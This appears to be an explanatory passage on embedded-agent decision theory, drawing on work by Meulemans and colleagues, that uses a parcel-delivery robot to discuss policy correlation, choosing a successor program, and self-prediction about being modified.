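The strangers' program (e) can correlate more closely with P than P's own successor does. Suppose the strangers faced the same problem in the aisle and found the same solution, so (e) matches P's choice 90% of the time. The better planner (c) often finds detours that P would miss and matches P only 60% of the time. P then cooperates with (e) and defects against (c), even though (c) may be the program P would most like to install.

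Candidate (f), the version with the flipped sign, may match P almost perfectly in the aisle, where the goal makes no difference, and do the opposite at the loading dock. A machine that always does the opposite of P is as informative about P as a copy is. Its functional similarity can be just as high, because, as Meulemans and colleagues note, the formula measures any link between policy and environment, including one between dissimilar policies. P's conditional probabilities distinguish such a machine from a copy. Against a machine that always did the opposite in the aisle, P would get 5 parcels by defecting and none by cooperating.

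These correlations help P decide how to act alongside another machine, but not which machine should replace it. To decide that, P has to predict what would happen after the replacement. P's hypotheses can represent this better than AIXI's can, because each one describes a universe that generates P's actions as well as its observations. For example, one universe might contain a magnet that wipes P's chip and leaves P standing still.

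Whether P uses that prediction depends on how it plans. With unlimited planning, it assumes it will choose the best action at every later step, whatever its hypotheses predict about its behaviour. It therefore seems likely to drive past the magnet, as the ignorant robot did. If P plans only one step ahead, it uses its predictions of its own later actions, so once it has learned about magnets, it should expect to stand still. But an agent that plans this way may never converge to a best response. Having P plan further ahead as time passes restores convergence, but P then relies on its self-predictions only for an increasingly distant future.

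Meulemans and colleagues list as an open problem how an embedded agent can safely change its decision algorithm or goals. Their agents can learn to predict a program like (c), but the theory includes no procedure for examining such a program before installing it.
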